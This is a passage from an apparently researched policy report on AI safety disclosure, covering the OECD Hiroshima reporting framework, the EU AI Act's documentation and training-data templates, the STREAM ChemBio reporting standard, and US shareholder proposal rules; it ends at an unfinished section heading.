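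Some of this vagueness came from the questions. Many asked whether an organisation does something, which it can answer truthfully without explaining what it does. On privacy, companies tended to reply that they had policies and say little about how they remove personal details from training data. Bogen and colleagues suggest follow-up questions, such as whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who makes decisions in high-risk situations. They also warn that asking for too much detail could put smaller companies off.

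The survey received 110 responses, and about half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Respondents came from LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels on related subjects. Since these groups probably follow AI policy more closely than most people, awareness among the general public is likely to be lower.

### What the people who wrote the reports said

Online interviews by researchers from the University of Tokyo and two other Japanese universities help to explain why the reports were so different. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participating organisations, mostly those who had drafted the answers. The interviews took 30 to 45 minutes per company, and the researchers promised anonymity.

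The drafters had five audiences in mind. Some wrote for international bodies such as the G7, to show that they were following emerging norms. Some wanted national policymakers to see them as ready for regulation. Companies that sell to other businesses wrote for customers' engineers and compliance officers, and their reports were usually more technical. Others wrote for the public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs, and tried to keep the language simple. Many also valued the effect on their own staff, because departments had to agree on who was responsible for what.

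This internal benefit favours the questionnaire, since a company can gain from answering even if nobody outside reads the report. But it could also mislead a standard-setter, because if the main benefit comes from getting departments to talk, an internal document would provide it too, and the company could be more candid in it.

Many drafters found the purpose of some questions unclear and didn't know how much detail to give. They were unsure whether to describe one model or the whole company, and those whose companies both build and use AI didn't know which role to write from. Several called the questionnaire too long, repetitive and hard to complete. Some asked for a word or page limit after seeing other companies' reports.

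The amount of work also varied. Some companies mainly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new data. Several Japanese companies said that explaining the exercise to other departments and coordinating with them was a significant challenge. This is some of the most direct evidence that coordination makes AI safety questionnaires burdensome, though nobody recorded how many hours it took.

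All 11 organisations interviewed were large. The researchers also contacted the other eight, but could not interview them, in some cases because nobody replied. These were Anthropic, TELUS, ai21, KYP.ai, Data Privacy and AI, MGOIT, West Lake and Fayston Preparatory School. So the interviews left out every small or medium-sized organisation in the first group, as well as the frontier developer that had answered almost entirely with links. They also covered only organisations that had completed the form, and any that gave up halfway might have complained more.

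Ema and colleagues would keep one questionnaire and have each organisation name its main audience at the top, because they think separate versions would make the form less flexible and coherent. In the Brookings study, Bogen and colleagues also suggest that organisations name their readers, but they want the framework itself to be clearer about whom it serves, perhaps with a plain summary and a technical annex. A label chosen by the company helps a reader interpret one report, but it doesn't make two reports comparable if one is written for job applicants and the other for engineers, so whoever asks the questions has to choose the reader if the reports are to be compared.

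### Objections to ranking

In June 2025 Ema and colleagues held a meeting for companies, officials and academics, where they presented a sample ranking and possible criteria for evaluating the reports. Some participants objected strongly, and Ema and colleagues came to agree that simple scores could discourage companies from taking part. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. A company that knows it will gain points for mentioning red-teaming can mention it without doing more of it.

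A ranking based only on voluntary reports can also put candid companies at a disadvantage. A company that files a candid report may come last, while a competitor that files nothing gets no score. Similarly, Kolt and colleagues write that developers may hesitate to expose themselves by reporting unless they know that their rivals will do the same. A ranking that covers every developer, including those that decline to answer, avoids this.

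On the other side, Bogen and colleagues point out that reporting does little for the reputation of a company with strong practices if outsiders can't see that it is better than its peers. They add that companies may oppose comparison because it would reveal gaps. Ema and colleagues do not say who objected at the June meeting. The objections are evidence that some participants disliked the idea, but not that any company would have stopped reporting. Nobody has tested whether companies would stop, which would mean publishing scores and counting who files the next year. As a cautious alternative, Bogen and colleagues propose letting readers filter the reports by size, role and subject and make their own comparisons.

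### Version 2.0

After the first round, participants asked for drop-down menus, clearer guidance and separate modules for different roles, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. The OECD tested a revised form with organisations from seven countries and launched it on 28 May 2026. Version 2.0 distinguishes model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role (OECD, 2026). Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a description. Organisations can also refer to tools in the OECD's existing catalogue instead of explaining them in full, and new questions cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

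The OECD made the form more structured and, for many organisations, easier to complete, but did not turn it into a fixed template that prescribes how to test a model. The separate roles address poor fit, and the tick-boxes make it possible to count answers.

According to OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of these reported specific practices for identifying the risks, and eight described assessments that cover the tools, data and systems the model can reach as well as the model itself. In its analysis of the first cycle, the OECD (2025) could say only that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to manage risk. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed the wide variation in those first reports partly to the unstructured form.

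The new counts are still based on self-reports. They also give a micro-enterprise the same weight as OpenAI, so readers can't tell from them whether the eight organisations with the broadest assessments include the companies whose agents could do the most damage. A separate count for model developers would be more useful to someone concerned with severe risks.

### Pledges and reports

Version 2.0 launched with a list of more than 50 organisations that had promised to use it. Of the 55 organisations on the OECD's list of pledges, 20 appear among those that had reported by 30 November 2026, six months after the launch. Some of the others may still report, since the OECD accepts reports at any time. Fourteen organisations, including Anthropic, reported without being on the list.

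The OECD's list has 35 published reports for 2026, up from 25 in 2025. The table combines both lists for the best-known developers, with page counts from Bogen and colleagues.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Pledge in May 2026 | Report by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, 10 pages | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, 30 pages | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes, 28 pages | Probably | Probably |
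| Microsoft | Yes, 60 pages | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, 23 pages | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |

Google's entries for 2026 are uncertain because one American report has no company name beside it. Google's 2025 report also has no company name beside it. xAI does not appear in any of the lists.

The number of reports rose from 25 in 2025 to 35 in 2026. Ten of the 2026 reports came from organisations listed under France, which had none in 2025. The number from other countries was 25 in both years. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the launch took place in Paris, so recruitment by the host country may explain the increase just as well as the new, more structured form does.

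The total also does not show that nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not filed again by the end of November 2026, although the OECD asks for an update every year. The nine included Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which had all pledged to use the new version. Another, TELUS Digital, may be relying on its parent company's report. It is unclear whether the others stopped because they were tired of the questions or because they saw no benefit from answering them.

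The OECD originally planned to cover reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next review. In November, the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gave a new cut-off of 15 January 2027 and described the review as forthcoming. The posts published so far count practices among the 31 early reports but do not compare the quality of the answers with the previous year's, so it is too early to say whether the new form has made frontier developers' answers more specific.

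### Open questions and the work of choosing

Open-ended questions allowed very different organisations to take part in the first cycle. A form that demanded test scores for dangerous capabilities would have been useless to a consulting firm or a school. Some people interviewed by Ema and colleagues also liked the loose definition of "advanced AI systems", because it let them cover newer developments such as small language models and agents.

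But this freedom created work, because each company had to choose its readers, decide which systems to cover and work out how much to say before it could start writing. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that the time this took could discourage interested companies, especially small ones without policy staff. So prescription can reduce effort as well as add to it. For example, a questionnaire could tell companies to report on their most capable released model, in at most 20 pages, for a regulator deciding what to inspect. That would make all three decisions for them, and it would demand much less than telling them which test to run.

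The case for openness also depends on who is supposed to answer. The OECD wants a wide range of organisations to learn from one another, so variety is valuable. A standard for frontier developers applies to about a dozen companies that do broadly similar work, so it can specify the reader and the scope without excluding other kinds of organisation, such as a school in Korea.

Clearer questions would not persuade every developer to report. Seventeen organisations helped to shape the original framework, but Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them filed a report in the first cycle. These organisations knew the questions unusually well, so confusion is unlikely to be the main reason. Some were not obvious candidates to report, such as SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates other companies, and LNE, a French testing laboratory. But Meta and Mistral AI, which develop large models, also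 helped with the design. They may have found the form too much work, or they may equally have preferred not to disclose or expected little in return.

### Reasons to take part

The main reward for completing the form is currently recognition. Organisations that do so can appear under the "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's website, though the OECD says this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. A report does not count as compliance with any other framework, so it doesn't automatically save a company work elsewhere. But in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce, which has filed in both years, presents reporting as an advantage over competitors. A company that sells software to other businesses has more reason to think so than one whose customers never ask about reporting.

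Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers should favour companies with meaningful reports when they buy AI systems, choose partners or award funding. One person Ema and colleagues interviewed thought that interest from shareholders and institutional investors could also be a strong motive. Procurement also supplies a reader with a decision to make, which the original form lacked. But buyers choose products, while most of the first reports described companies, so the reports would need an additional section on the system for sale. If buyers gave credit merely for filing, a report full of links would get as much credit as a careful one.

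Kolt and colleagues favour giving information only to those who contribute, but that incentive can't work when every report is public. Meta can read OpenAI's answers without publishing any of its own. A confidential section for participants could restore the incentive, though somebody would have to run it and protect its contents. Kolt and colleagues also propose that developers pay a deposit when they commit to reporting and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. The organisations that pledged to use version 2.0 had no money at stake.

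## Deciding how much to prescribe

Once a standard-setter has chosen a reader and a subject, it has to decide how much freedom to give developers in answering. A request can name a topic, ask an open question, fix the fields that every answer must contain, or fix the measure (the test and the number to report). The table shows a request about testing for biological misuse at each of these four levels. The last row uses the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures.

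| Level | The request | What the reader gains | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a topic | Report on your testing for biological misuse. | It fits every developer and stays current. | A sentence about taking the risk seriously is enough. |
| Ask an open question | How do you test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and what did you conclude? | Developers can give reasons and describe unusual methods. | Two answers may cover different things. |
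| Fix the fields | For each test, give its purpose, the number of questions, the model version, the safeguards in place, the score with its margin of error, the score of human experts, and the result that would have changed your conclusion. | Gaps are visible, and developers still choose their tests. | Scores from different tests can't be compared. |
| Fix the measure | Run the Virology Capabilities Test ten times on the model without safeguards, accept only complete sets of correct answers, and give the mean score with a 95% confidence interval. | Scores can be compared directly. | Dangers outside the test go unreported, and the test ages. |

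Moving from fixed fields to a fixed measure is the biggest step. A developer can fill in fields from records of tests it has already run, but may have to run a new test to report a measure. The standard-setter then decides part of the developer's research programme, and is responsible if it picks a poor test.

OpenAI's report on o3, a model it released in April 2025, shows how much the choice of test version matters. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so readers would have seen no progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

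A field for the test version would have warned readers. A prescribed measure would have given them the 44% and 35% directly, if it specified the harder version. But SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so a rule written in early 2025 might well have prescribed the easy version and made every developer's report equally uninformative.

### The EU's Model Documentation Form

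The EU's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose models on the European market to document them. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) use a standard form for this documentation, which the chair and vice-chair of the code's transparency chapter included to make the information easier to compile.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* starts with facts such as the model's name, release dates, size and licence. Further fields cover intended uses, the main stages of training, the sources and filtering of the data, and the computing power and energy used. Most written answers have a recommended length, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on the training process. The precision required for the most sensitive numbers depends on who will read them.

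| Fact | EU AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Computing power for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not given |
| Training time | Days, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges | Not given |
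| Energy for training | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | Same as the AI Office | Not given |

This is a practical way to handle trade secrecy, because only the readers with less need for the figure get a vaguer version. Designers who worry that a question is too sensitive usually drop it or make it vaguer for everyone. Even the authorities don't receive the information automatically. The AI Office has to request it, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for the items it strictly needs. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) adds that signatories must keep the documentation for at least ten years and normally have 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model.

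In parts of the form, the unit is fixed but the company chooses the method. Energy use, for example, must be reported in megawatt-hours, but each company describes its own method of calculation until the Commission sets one. If a supplier of computing power withholds the data needed, the company can enter "N/A" but must state what kind of information is missing. Companies also choose the task and hardware for reporting the computing power needed to run a model, so two figures in the same unit may not be comparable.

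There is little public evidence of how well the form works, because the authorities must keep completed forms confidential. The form also has no field for tests of dangerous capabilities, which the Code covers in a separate safety chapter. Its most useful feature as a model for safety reporting is therefore how it divides information between readers.

### Why the drafters dropped performance indicators

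The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained no key performance indicators. Its independent chairs said not to expect any in the final version either, and that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. They didn't give a specific reason, but several of their drafting principles count against fixed indicators. They wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent, so they avoided unnecessary proxy metrics. They also wanted a code that regulators could update quickly as the technology changed, and that recognised companies achieving equal or better safety in less burdensome ways, which is hard if every company has to meet the same target.

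The chairs also assumed that only a few companies would have models that posed systemic risk. Indicators are most useful to an official who has thousands of reports to sort, whereas an AI Office that receives a dozen or so can read each one. Lobbying may also have contributed, since the draft followed 336 survey responses to the previous version. But the chairs were not moving away from prescription in general, as the same draft included the Model Documentation Form, which has dozens of fixed fields.

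### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) but not red-teaming or studies of uplift (how much a model helps people to do something). It applies only to the quality of the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it describes the test well enough for readers to see its flaws.

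The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. The table paraphrases one criterion from each group.

| Group | Subject of the criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What the score can prove | Whether the score is strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges that would show either, the reason for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
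| Construction and grading | Number of questions | How many the model answered | If it answered only some, the size of the full test and how the developer chose them |
| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | Model version | Which versions the developer tested, with which safeguards, and whether any was the released one | If none was, an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Performance | Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of test runs as well, with the figures clearly labelled |
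| Baseline | Human scores | A summary of how people did on the test | The uncertainty, the reason for the statistic chosen, and any differences between the human test and the model's |
| Interpretation | Time to consider the results | Some statement of how long staff had before release | A rough figure, such as a number of days |

McCaslin and colleagues tried to make it hard for developers to give empty responses. They ask what experience the people who wrote the test questions have in the field and whether somebody independent reviewed the answers. They avoided questions such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, because a developer can satisfy those with almost anything. If a detail is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to a third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

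McCaslin and colleagues also wanted to avoid unnecessary work. Reporting should add little to the effort of a rigorous test, and they found by writing sample answers that a few sentences often suffice. But up to 18 criteria apply to each test and five can apply once to the whole report, so a developer with six tests could have as many as 113 items to cover. Many would be repeats, such as a description of safeguards that applies to all six tests. McCaslin and colleagues hope that their checklist and template will even save developers time, but only records of working hours could confirm this.

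The standard also makes developers repeat some published information. If a benchmark's designers have published human experts' scores, a developer gets credit only if it includes them in its own report. Repeating them takes little effort and saves each reader a search. Companies that answered the Hiroshima questionnaire with links left readers to find the information themselves.

Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had helped to write STREAM, applied its criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate the standard, so they show what developers disclosed without it but not whether developers would adopt it.

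Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by one or more reports, eight of them in full. No report met the other seven. The reports covered individual tests less completely. The o3 report met at least the minimum for 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and for 8 of 22 on another. On their best-described tests, the Claude report did so for 11 of 23 and the Gemini report for 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available, so a typical report would probably have done worse.

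The omissions limited what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini came out ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others, though the comparison on the virology test favours the model because the experts had taken a harder version. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required reasoning or only factual recall.

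None of the three reports included an example question for any test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also recommends including one, with hazardous details removed. Because the Forum is the industry's own body, the criterion is hard to dismiss as an excessive demand from outsiders.

Even detailed criteria left room for disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two reports with a near-final version of their criteria, then clarified the wording. Reed and colleagues still found they could not avoid subjective judgement. Two of them scored most of the tests separately, then all three met to settle differences, and they decided a few by majority vote. They also gave the companies' safety teams a chance to object. A regulator that wants to score reports this way should plan for similar work.

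### A compulsory template in use

The best available test of a compulsory AI template is the EU's template for summarising training data. Since August 2025, companies that place a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of the content they used to train it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this should help people such as copyright holders to exercise their rights. The six-page template has three sections, covering general information, data sources and how the company processed the data, for example to remove illegal content. The AI Office could take action against companies only from 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the requirement began.

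*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a method for grading these summaries, developed at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. It breaks the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the company gives its name and, separately, its contact details. Each check falls under one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a grade for transparency, while accessibility and comprehension count towards one for usefulness.

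A grader scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights the score by importance. The lab averages the results into percentages and converts them into grades from A+ to F. It ignores fields that don't apply to a model, but counts optional fields as compulsory to reward companies that go further. A company can therefore answer everything the law requires and still lose marks. In the first round, one person scored each summary and a second checked the scores, which is less reliable than two independent gradings.

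In January 2026 the AI Accountability Lab found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. On 7 August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, 38 of which the lab had graded. The lab thought another 20 models should have had one. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 as missing.

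The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the share of expected summaries that the lab found hardly changed, going from 66% to 63%. Some of the shortfall depends on how the lab counts models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the lab admits might be lawful if one model is based on the other. The lab decided to treat such models as separate from then on, which would raise the number of missing summaries.

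The December grades for some of the best-known developers, and for two that did well, were as follows.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
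| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

All six of OpenAI's summaries received the same pair of grades, as did Mistral's five and Meta's three. Each company probably adapted a standard text, since separate teams deciding how much to reveal about each model would likely have received different grades.

The lab concluded that most providers were trying to tick boxes to avoid real compliance. Its examples suggest that many answers are empty. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" filter illegal content in a particular way. Most companies named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they had used. These answers look like box-ticking, but they may have causes other than a wish to avoid compliance.

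The template may be too loose. The Act's preamble, as quoted in Open Future's *AI Act training data transparency for GPAI models* (2024), calls for a "simple, and effective" template that companies can answer in narrative form. Blankvoort and colleagues found that this led to very different documents and made grading harder. In August, the lab found that no provider had listed the websites its crawlers (programs that collect web pages) had visited, but looseness can't be the reason, because the template includes an explicit question about them.

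Secrecy and fear of lawsuits explain the missing websites better. A list of sites could show competitors how a company selects its data and give the sites' owners evidence for a legal claim. Reddit had already sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly collecting its users' comments, and the lab noticed that no summary mentioned any data source then being disputed in court. But secrecy doesn't explain why some companies, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, since a crawler normally sends its name to every site it visits.

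Late enforcement could explain when the summaries appeared. The same template had been available since July 2025, but the largest developers published nothing until the deadline approached. In January Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements. The prospect of fines probably got the summaries published, but it had not made them specific by December, when the AI Office was still investigating. If the office demands corrections and the next summaries name crawlers and websites, weak enforcement will have been a large part of the problem.

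Checklist fatigue is a poor explanation for the low grades, because Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative did far better than companies with many more staff. They may have had less to hide, since a developer that trains on open or licensed data can answer easily. Bria AI scored well partly because it uses only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail.

Two findings also apply to safety reporting. A compulsory template with an enforcement date can prompt companies to report when they would otherwise wait, and a fixed field doesn't guarantee a useful answer from a company that would rather not give one. The grades apply less well. Copyright holders who read a data summary may sue the company that wrote it, whereas a safety regulator can receive sensitive answers in confidence. A company also knows, or could find out, which websites it used. It is harder to establish whether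 a model would help someone make a weapon, so vague answers about safety will more often reflect real uncertainty.

### When a fixed measure misleads

The case for prescription is that readers can compare companies and see what each has left out. A developer that has to report human experts' scores can't describe a model that beats those scores as a modest improvement on its previous one.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes common criteria for deciding when a model gives too much help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each test would use a standard description of the attacker and their resources. Developers now set and test such thresholds in very different ways, so common criteria would make their results much easier to compare.

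One objection is that a measure can stop being useful. Once every leading model gets nearly all the questions right, the score no longer distinguishes between them, but a rule may still require developers to run the test. Reed and colleagues suspect that models had reached the ceiling of the easier version, so the identical scores of o1 and o3 may be an early example. Fields stay useful for longer, because readers will still need to know which model version a developer tested after today's tests are obsolete.

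Another objection is that companies will optimise for the measure. SecureBio, which tests models for developers, takes precautions against this. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' results on those with their results on the rest. It also reports only overall scores, so that companies can't work on individual questions, and forbids them to train on its tests.

When a test measures dangerous capabilities, though, a developer usually benefits from a low score, and can get one by putting less effort into the test. It can test the model with safeguards switched on, as McCaslin and colleagues warn, or give it too little time or too few tools. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this. Readers need to know how the developer ran the test, so even a fixed measure needs fields that record the test conditions.

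For some subjects, nobody yet knows what to measure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. A regulator could still require a number, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. But a developer could raise that share by testing easy requests, and readers might mistake the result for a measure of safety.

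### When to fix the measure and when to ask for reasons

These cases suggest that a standard-setter should prescribe a measure only if every developer can obtain it in the same way, a company can't easily improve the figure without improving what it stands for, and somebody will use the comparison to make a decision. Otherwise, the standard-setter should prescribe the fields and ask for reasons.

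The number of test runs, the date of the final results and the date of release are clearly worth requiring in every report. The time between the last two dates, for example, shows whether staff had days or weeks to consider a dangerous result. Computing power is worth including if the regulator also fixes the method of calculation. A score on a biology test is worth including only while the test separates strong models from weak ones and someone checks how the developer ran it. Measures of how well safeguards work aren't ready to be required yet.

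"Comply or explain" is useful for measures that fit most developers but not all. Under such a rule, familiar from corporate governance codes, a company either follows a requirement or explains why it hasn't. Several of STREAM's criteria work this way. A developer that has no human scores can explain that they would be infeasible or uninformative, but must then offer another comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. A developer that used a model to grade answers without checking its grades against human ones can still get full credit by explaining why.

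Explanations can become boilerplate too, such as "not feasible at this time". In an acceptable explanation, the developer should name the obstacle, describe what it did instead and state how the change affects its conclusion. One of the sample answers by McCaslin and colleagues names the obstacle well, attributing the lack of human scores to export controls and estimating that approval would have taken six to twelve months. SecureBio has a similar rule that when it removes details from a report, it states whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

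A regulator can also learn by comparing companies' explanations for departing from a measure. If one company departs from a measure that all the others use, the regulator should question that company. If most companies depart from it for the same reason, the measure is probably out of date and the regulator should replace it.

For biological misuse, a standard could therefore require the fields for every test the developer relies on, together with one common test that expires after a year unless the regulator renews it. A developer could replace the common test with a better one if it explained the choice and gave the regulator both sets of results for the first year. This would take more work than answering an open question, mainly because of the extra test, but it would let a reader compare developers without making them all depend on a test that no longer works.

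## Wording requests from shareholders

Investors in American companies can also ask for safety reports, and they too have to decide how much to prescribe. They ask through a shareholder proposal, a short text that the company prints in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting so that they can vote without attending. Opponents of these proposals often complain that the wording is too prescriptive. Votes on AI proposals allow a rough test of whether such wording reduces support, though the requests investors will back may differ from those a developer is willing to answer.

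### How a proposal gets onto the ballot

The SEC's *Shareholder proposals* (Rule 14a-8) sets the conditions for filing a proposal. An investor must have held at least $25,000 of the company's voting shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Each person may submit one proposal per meeting, and it can't exceed 500 words, including the argument for it. The word limit applies only to the proposal, so a 30-word sentence can ask for a report that takes a company months to write.

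The company can leave a proposal off the ballot on any of 13 grounds, some of which resemble precautions a careful questionnaire designer would take. For example, it may exclude a request that it has already substantially carried out, or one that largely repeats another proposal on the same ballot. It may also exclude a proposal on a subject that, in recent years, received less than 5% of the votes cast if shareholders have voted on it once, less than 15% if twice, or less than 25% if three or more times.

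Almost all proposals are advisory. State law generally puts the board in charge of the business (Congressional Research Service, *The Shareholder Proposal Rule*, 2026), so shareholders can usually only request or recommend something, unless they are amending the bylaws. A board can ignore even a majority vote, but many boards don't. In 2014, less than 1% of S&P 500 companies let large shareholders add their own candidates for director to the company's proxy materials. By 2024, after many proposals had won majorities, 85% did.

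Investors withdraw other proposals before a vote in return for a concession. The rule creates an opportunity for this bargaining by requiring investors to offer the company a meeting between 10 and 30 days after they file.

As of December 2026, shareholders can file proposals at listed companies that develop large AI models, including Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private at the start of the year. Anyone who buys shares on a company's first day of trading must hold them for at least a year before filing a proposal, so new public investors in any of these three could not file one before 2027. Shareholder proposals are therefore a poor way to reach some of the most important developers for now.

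### Where detail becomes micromanagement

A company can exclude shareholder proposals about its "ordinary business", including proposals that micromanage it. The SEC has described micromanaging proposals as those that go into intricate detail or impose specific deadlines or methods for complex policies. A company can exclude such a proposal even if its subject is important. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the chemical company DuPont exclude a request to stop making ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons one year earlier than planned.

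SEC staff have changed their minds several times about how strictly to apply the test, usually after a change of administration. Their 2019 guidance compared two climate proposals. The staff had let a company exclude one that asked for annual reports on short-, medium- and long-term targets that matched the Paris Agreement. They had not let a company exclude the other, which asked if and how it planned to reduce its contribution to climate change. The staff became more tolerant of detail in 2021 and went back to the stricter approach in February 2025.

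*Beyond the Pendulum* (Lewis and Foda, 2025) reviews the staff's decisions in the season that followed. Lewis and Foda work for the Shareholder Rights Group and side with investors who file proposals, but the decisions they list give a good idea of which wordings survived.

| Company | What the proposal asked for | SEC staff's decision |
|---|---|---|
| State Street | A report on whether and how its climate finance strategy addresses the concerns of workers and communities | Stays on the ballot |
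| Amazon | A report on how it will meet its climate commitments as AI and data centres use more energy | Stays on the ballot |
| Columbia Sportswear | Targets for cutting emissions, with management free to choose their scope | Stays on the ballot |
| Ford | A policy of not interfering with workers' right to organise | Company may exclude it |
| Tesla | A moratorium on minerals from deep-sea mining | Company may exclude it |
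| Targa Resources | A report on how it intends to cut its full range of operational emissions in line with the Paris Agreement | Company may exclude it |

Requests that left the outcome open did best, but an investor could not have predicted every decision from the wording. Targa's proposal asked for a report, much as Amazon's did. Domino's Pizza was allowed to exclude a request for a plan to meet climate ambitions that the company itself had announced.

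Lewis and Foda also describe a dilemma for anyone who wants a company to publish more than it already does. The company can call a specific request micromanagement, and it can answer a general one by saying that it has already done what the investor wants. An investor who finds a gap in a developer's safety framework therefore has to name the missing information without dictating how the company should produce it.

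### The SEC stops refereeing

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal normally asked SEC staff to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement action. The staff stopped answering most of these requests on 17 November 2025. The only exception, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Issues Statement Revising Its Role in the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2025), was for claims that a proposal was improper under state law. A company could still get a letter of "no objection" by stating that it had a basis for the exclusion, a process that the law firm A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) likens to a rubber stamp. The staff stopped issuing these letters on 14 August 2026, according to Keel, May and colleagues' *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*. The grounds for exclusion remained in force, but each company now applies them itself.

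In September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to abolish the rule. SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave the matter to state law and companies' governing documents. The SEC argues that it never had the authority to make the rule, and also objects to the costs and to how few proposals win majorities. Comments closed on 20 November, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026). Some commenters warned that abolition could lead to more lawsuits, Corso reported in *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (2026).

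A&O Shearman doubt that the change will come in time to affect the 2027 meetings. If it does come, an investor may still be able to raise a proposal at a meeting, but would generally have to send its own materials to the other shareholders, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. Few small investors could afford this at a company the size of Alphabet.

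The first season after SEC staff stopped ruling on most requests to exclude shareholder proposals was calmer than many people expected. Investors submitted 627 proposals, 19% fewer than in 2025, and A&O Shearman saw no sign that companies had become unusually aggressive about excluding them. But investors filed six lawsuits, which is a lot by historical standards. In one, New York pension funds sued AT&T for leaving out a proposal on workforce diversity data, and AT&T soon agreed to include it.

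Amazon's record is less reassuring. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports that Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025. SEC staff agreed about five, investors withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. SEC staff might have agreed with Amazon about some of these, and one company's record doesn't establish a trend. But careful wording offers less protection when the company decides whether to exclude a proposal, unless the investor is prepared to sue.

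### How investors voted on AI

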